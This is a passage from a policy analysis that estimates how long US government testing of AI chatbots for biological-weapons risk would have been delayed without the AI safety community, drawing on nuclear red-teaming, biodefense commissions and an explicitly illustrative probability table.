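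The nuclear case is a limited guide to biology because the government controls nuclear secrets. Anthropic explained in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* that a private company would struggle to evaluate nuclear risk alone because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. A company can hire consultants to test its chatbot for biological danger, as Anthropic did in 2023, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and the experts work in universities and private firms. No federal agency has similar control over biological knowledge, so none has as obvious a duty to act.

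In October 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum put NNSA in charge of testing leading models for nuclear and radiological risk, but only asked the Department of Energy to help coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). RAND had contributed recommendations to the earlier order that first extended the department's work to biology. So the nuclear program is good evidence that defense agencies would have tested chatbots for some dangers, but much weaker evidence that they would have moved on to biology without prompting.

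The nuclear work continued after the change of administration. In its 2025 budget testimony, NNSA told Congress that it was using red teaming to reduce the risk of an adversary or a non-state group exploiting AI.

### Acting after a shock

Governments also act when something frightens them, as the US government did in 2026 over AI hacking. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May the White House had a draft order ready and had invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. Even with the postponement, the order for classified tests came about two months after the alarm.

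Less than two weeks later, the administration went beyond testing and put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions around the start of July. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked them to fears about cybersecurity.

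According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the June order closely mirrors the Biden requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. This overstates the similarity, since the earlier rule was compulsory and covered biology. But within 17 months of revoking that rule, the administration did build another system for seeing what companies' models could do, for its own reasons.

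A biological shock might not have worked in the same way. Hacking ability is easy to see, because an engineer can check within minutes whether a program breaks into a computer. But a chatbot's ability to help with a biological weapon stays hidden until somebody measures it or uses it. Without tests, the government might have had to wait for an attack or a near miss to discover it.

A company can sometimes catch a near miss by watching how people use its product. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several kinds of misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026)). Such an announcement could easily have prompted a federal testing program if none had existed. But Anthropic was watching for such misuse because its staff already took the danger seriously. A company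 monitoring only for fraud would probably have missed some of it.

A demonstration is a safer kind of shock. One example is the box of test tubes that Rocco Casagrande carried into a White House briefing in 2023. Casagrande is a former weapons inspector who works in biosecurity, so he would have been there to alarm officials even without the safety community. Some kind of shock before the end of 2026 is therefore fairly likely without that community, though its date is very uncertain.

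### The case against

The strongest evidence against the commissions is that the biotechnology commission's final report proposed no tests of AI models for biological danger, even though other people had already completed most of the steps. By April 2025, several groups had published testing methods, two leading companies had given a federal institute access to their models, and four biosecurity organizations had asked the commission to recommend compulsory tests, so it only had to endorse them. Leaving out tests fit a strategy to make America innovate faster and slow China down. The commission's concern with biological data was mostly to protect people's privacy and companies' secrets.

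A good objection is that the commission may have been relying on the AI Safety Institute, in which case its silence shows little about a world without the institute. But the commission also left open the gap in legal authority that the four groups had pointed out. And without CSET's and RAND's work on the subject, much of it paid for by the safety community's largest funder, the staff would have had less reason to write about chatbots and biological weapons.

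A focus on China doesn't rule out testing. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats American dominance over China as essential, yet recommends that government-licensed auditors enforce biological safeguards in the most advanced models. Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser, covered general-purpose models at length in the Harvard study she led that year. Her core advisers included Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA when it began testing Claude, and Jason Matheny (Sherwood-Randall and colleagues). So national security thinkers can come to support model testing from their own premises. But these reports came out three years after the first public results and could draw on what companies and researchers had found in the meantime.

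### A commission that had only biology to think about

A third commission, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, is a useful comparison because, unlike the other two, it had no instructions from Congress about competitiveness or industry to distract it. Congress did not create it. Former senior politicians lead the commission, which dates from 2014 and is privately funded, according to *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). It studies biological attacks, emerging diseases and laboratory accidents. If worry about biological weapons were enough to lead a group of Washington insiders to test AI models, this commission should have done so early.

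The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published a new edition of its main report, *The National Blueprint for Biodefense*, on April 17, 2024. This was 13 months after OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4 and eight days after the four groups wrote to the biotechnology commission. The report made 36 recommendations with 185 action items. The first ones it highlighted were for stronger White House leadership, a regular review of biodefense strategy, cleaner indoor air, and more money for vaccines and treatments.

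The blueprint opens with an imaginary hearing held after terrorists or a foreign state have killed at least 280,000 Americans with a modified virus. The chair lists eight failures that let the attack happen, including poor intelligence, slow detection and thin stockpiles. AI does not appear in the story, either as a tool the attackers used or as something the government should have checked.

Two years later, in July 2026, the commission changed its advice and added AI as the sixteenth priority in its technology program. In the update, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it called for standard benchmarks, structured red teaming, uplift trials that others can repeat, and secure facilities for testing models before deployment. It wanted these "in advance of, rather than during, a crisis", and noted that no federal framework yet required developers to evaluate biological risk before release. HSToday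 reported that Tom Ridge, the commission's co-chair and a former Secretary of Homeland Security, called the federal government "simply not equipped" for these advances.

The commission changed its mind mostly because of evidence from AI companies and the people who test their models. The update's main claim is that, in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. The commission did not cite a source for this claim, but the description closely matches trials by Anthropic, which gave participants up to two days to draft such a plan. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards.

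There were few other candidates. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. It evidently did not count OpenAI's study of GPT-4, perhaps because it looked at newer models. Two contractors recruited groups of eight to ten people for Anthropic's trial, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the participants' plans against a detailed rubric.

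The commission had prepared the update with a public meeting on June 4, 2026, and the agenda in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) shows fairly clearly whom it was learning from. The 11 panelists included the people responsible for weapons risks at OpenAI and Anthropic, two RAND researchers, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and SecureBio, and Jonas Sandbrink, who had helped to set up Britain's testing institute. Another was Ryan Ritterson, a former Deloitte specialist who had earlier been a partner at Gryphon Scientific, the firm Anthropic had approached in February 2023. None of the 11 worked for a federal agency. The commission cited OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) for the argument that companies and government should share information about threats.

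The comparison is flawed because the commission had contact with the safety community. Its 2024 blueprint thanks Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's work on biosecurity. The commission also had at least one person on staff who knew the subject. The update cites a 2020 paper on the risks of combining AI and biotechnology by John T. O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson, and a John T. O'Brien was the commission's research principal when the blueprint came out. These connections make the delay more striking, because the commission still did not ask for tests until 40 months after March 2023.

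It seems reasonable that the commission waited. By April 2024, the studies by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect, and the commission had cleaner air and vaccines to argue for. It changed its advice when the evidence changed. But a body that waits for evidence of danger depends on others to look for it. The safety community funded tests while there was still little to find, because it expected later models to be more dangerous.

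### An estimate, with invented numbers

Nobody can observe the world without the safety community, so the following numbers are only an illustration, meant to show which assumptions matter. The starting point is March 2023, when OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4 tests.

- **A commission-led route.** Congress adopts the staff's NIST option in the defense act of December 2024, as it did with the sandbox. The AI Safety Institute took 12 months from its announcement to its first published test, and the same pace here leads to December 2025, a delay of 33 months. Its probability is 10 percent, slightly more than the 8 percent from the chain of five steps.
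- **A shock-led route.** At best, the weapons laboratories turn from nuclear to biological tests a year after Turk's testimony, a delay of 18 months. At worst, security agencies add biology in August 2026 to the tests that the June order set up, which makes 41 months. The middle is about 30 months, and the probability is 60 percent.
- **No testing by the end of 2026.** The probability is the remaining 30 percent. The delay counts as 45 months, the time from March 2023 to December 2026, although it would really be longer.

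The expected delay is each delay multiplied by its probability, all added together:

0.10 × 33 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.30 × 45 = 34.8 months

That is almost three years, which would put the start of testing in February 2026. The date is an average across the three scenarios, none of which has testing begin in that month, so it is not a forecast.

| Change to the assumptions | Probabilities (commission, shock, none) | Delays in months | Expected delay |
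|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 60%, 30% | 33, 30, 45 | 35 months |
| Commission route three times as likely | 30%, 40%, 30% | 33, 30, 45 | 35 months |
| Early shock | 10%, 60%, 30% | 33, 18, 45 | 28 months |
| Late shock | 10%, 60%, 30% | 33, 41, 45 | 41 months |
| If not by 2026, then at the end of 2028 | 10%, 60%, 30% | 33, 30, 69 | 42 months |
| Shared funders gone too, so fewer biosecurity experts | 5%, 45%, 50% | 33, 30, 45 | 38 months |
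| Half of the shock-led programs never test American chatbots | 10%, 30%, 60% | 33, 30, 45 | 39 months |

Tripling the biotechnology commission's chances adds only about half a month to the result, because its route is no faster than the alternative. The date of the shock matters much more, since each six-month change in it moves the result by 3.6 months. It is also the input with the least evidence.

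The three scenarios leave out commercial caution. An AI company that wasn't worried about catastrophe might still have asked a few weapons experts to try its chatbot, because a product that explains how to make a weapon is terrible publicity. If such caution had a one in four chance of producing regular tests within a year, the expected delay would fall to about 29 months. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, many large companies had no careful trials to list in 2025, which is a reason not to put the chance much higher, at least for trials of that kind.

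The estimate's most doubtful assumption is that AI would have advanced at the same speed. Worry about AI helped to create the leading companies as well as their tests. Axios notes that Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of concern that AI could endanger humanity. Without that worry, ChatGPT might have appeared later or come from a different company. If models had also arrived later, tests that came three years late might have been only one year late relative to the models' progress.

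In June 2025, OpenAI already expected its next models to reach its "high" level of biological risk. On the starting assumptions, if the models had arrived on schedule, the delay would have meant that companies sold such models for more than half a year before anyone regularly checked them.

### What defense-led tests would have looked like

Most of the programs defense agencies have designed for themselves are classified. The October 2024 memorandum, posted online as *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, gave NNSA 120 days to try to develop rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear danger, with classified and unclassified tests and access to secret threat information. The June 2026 order also calls for "a classified benchmarking process" (Federal Register). Biologists outside the government could not have checked the results of such a program, and smaller developers could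 not have copied its methods.

Secret tests would still have been useful to companies. After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear topics, at a level of classification that let the company use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic would not share users' data, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic said it would offer the approach to its competitors.

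The agencies would also have run the tests themselves, probably with narrower methods. The memorandum's passage on nuclear risks calls for automated evaluations and a way for people to red-team the models, but not for uplift studies, which began with AI companies and RAND.

A program could also have concentrated on foreign models, especially Chinese ones with downloadable weights, since testing those needs no company's permission and fits the defense framing. The government's published summaries since mid-2025 have concentrated on such models. Alternatively, a program could have tested only biological design tools, as the biotechnology commission's staff might have preferred. Either program would have counted as testing AI for biological danger, but neither would have tested the American chatbots that a novice is most likely to use.

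Defense-led testing might still have been stronger at keeping dangerous models off the market. Nothing in their voluntary agreements stops OpenAI and Anthropic from releasing a model, whatever an outside tester finds. In June 2026, the government took two models off the market within days on national security grounds. An agency that had found a chatbot dangerous in biology might have used the same power, and the company would have had little chance to dispute evidence it was not allowed to see.
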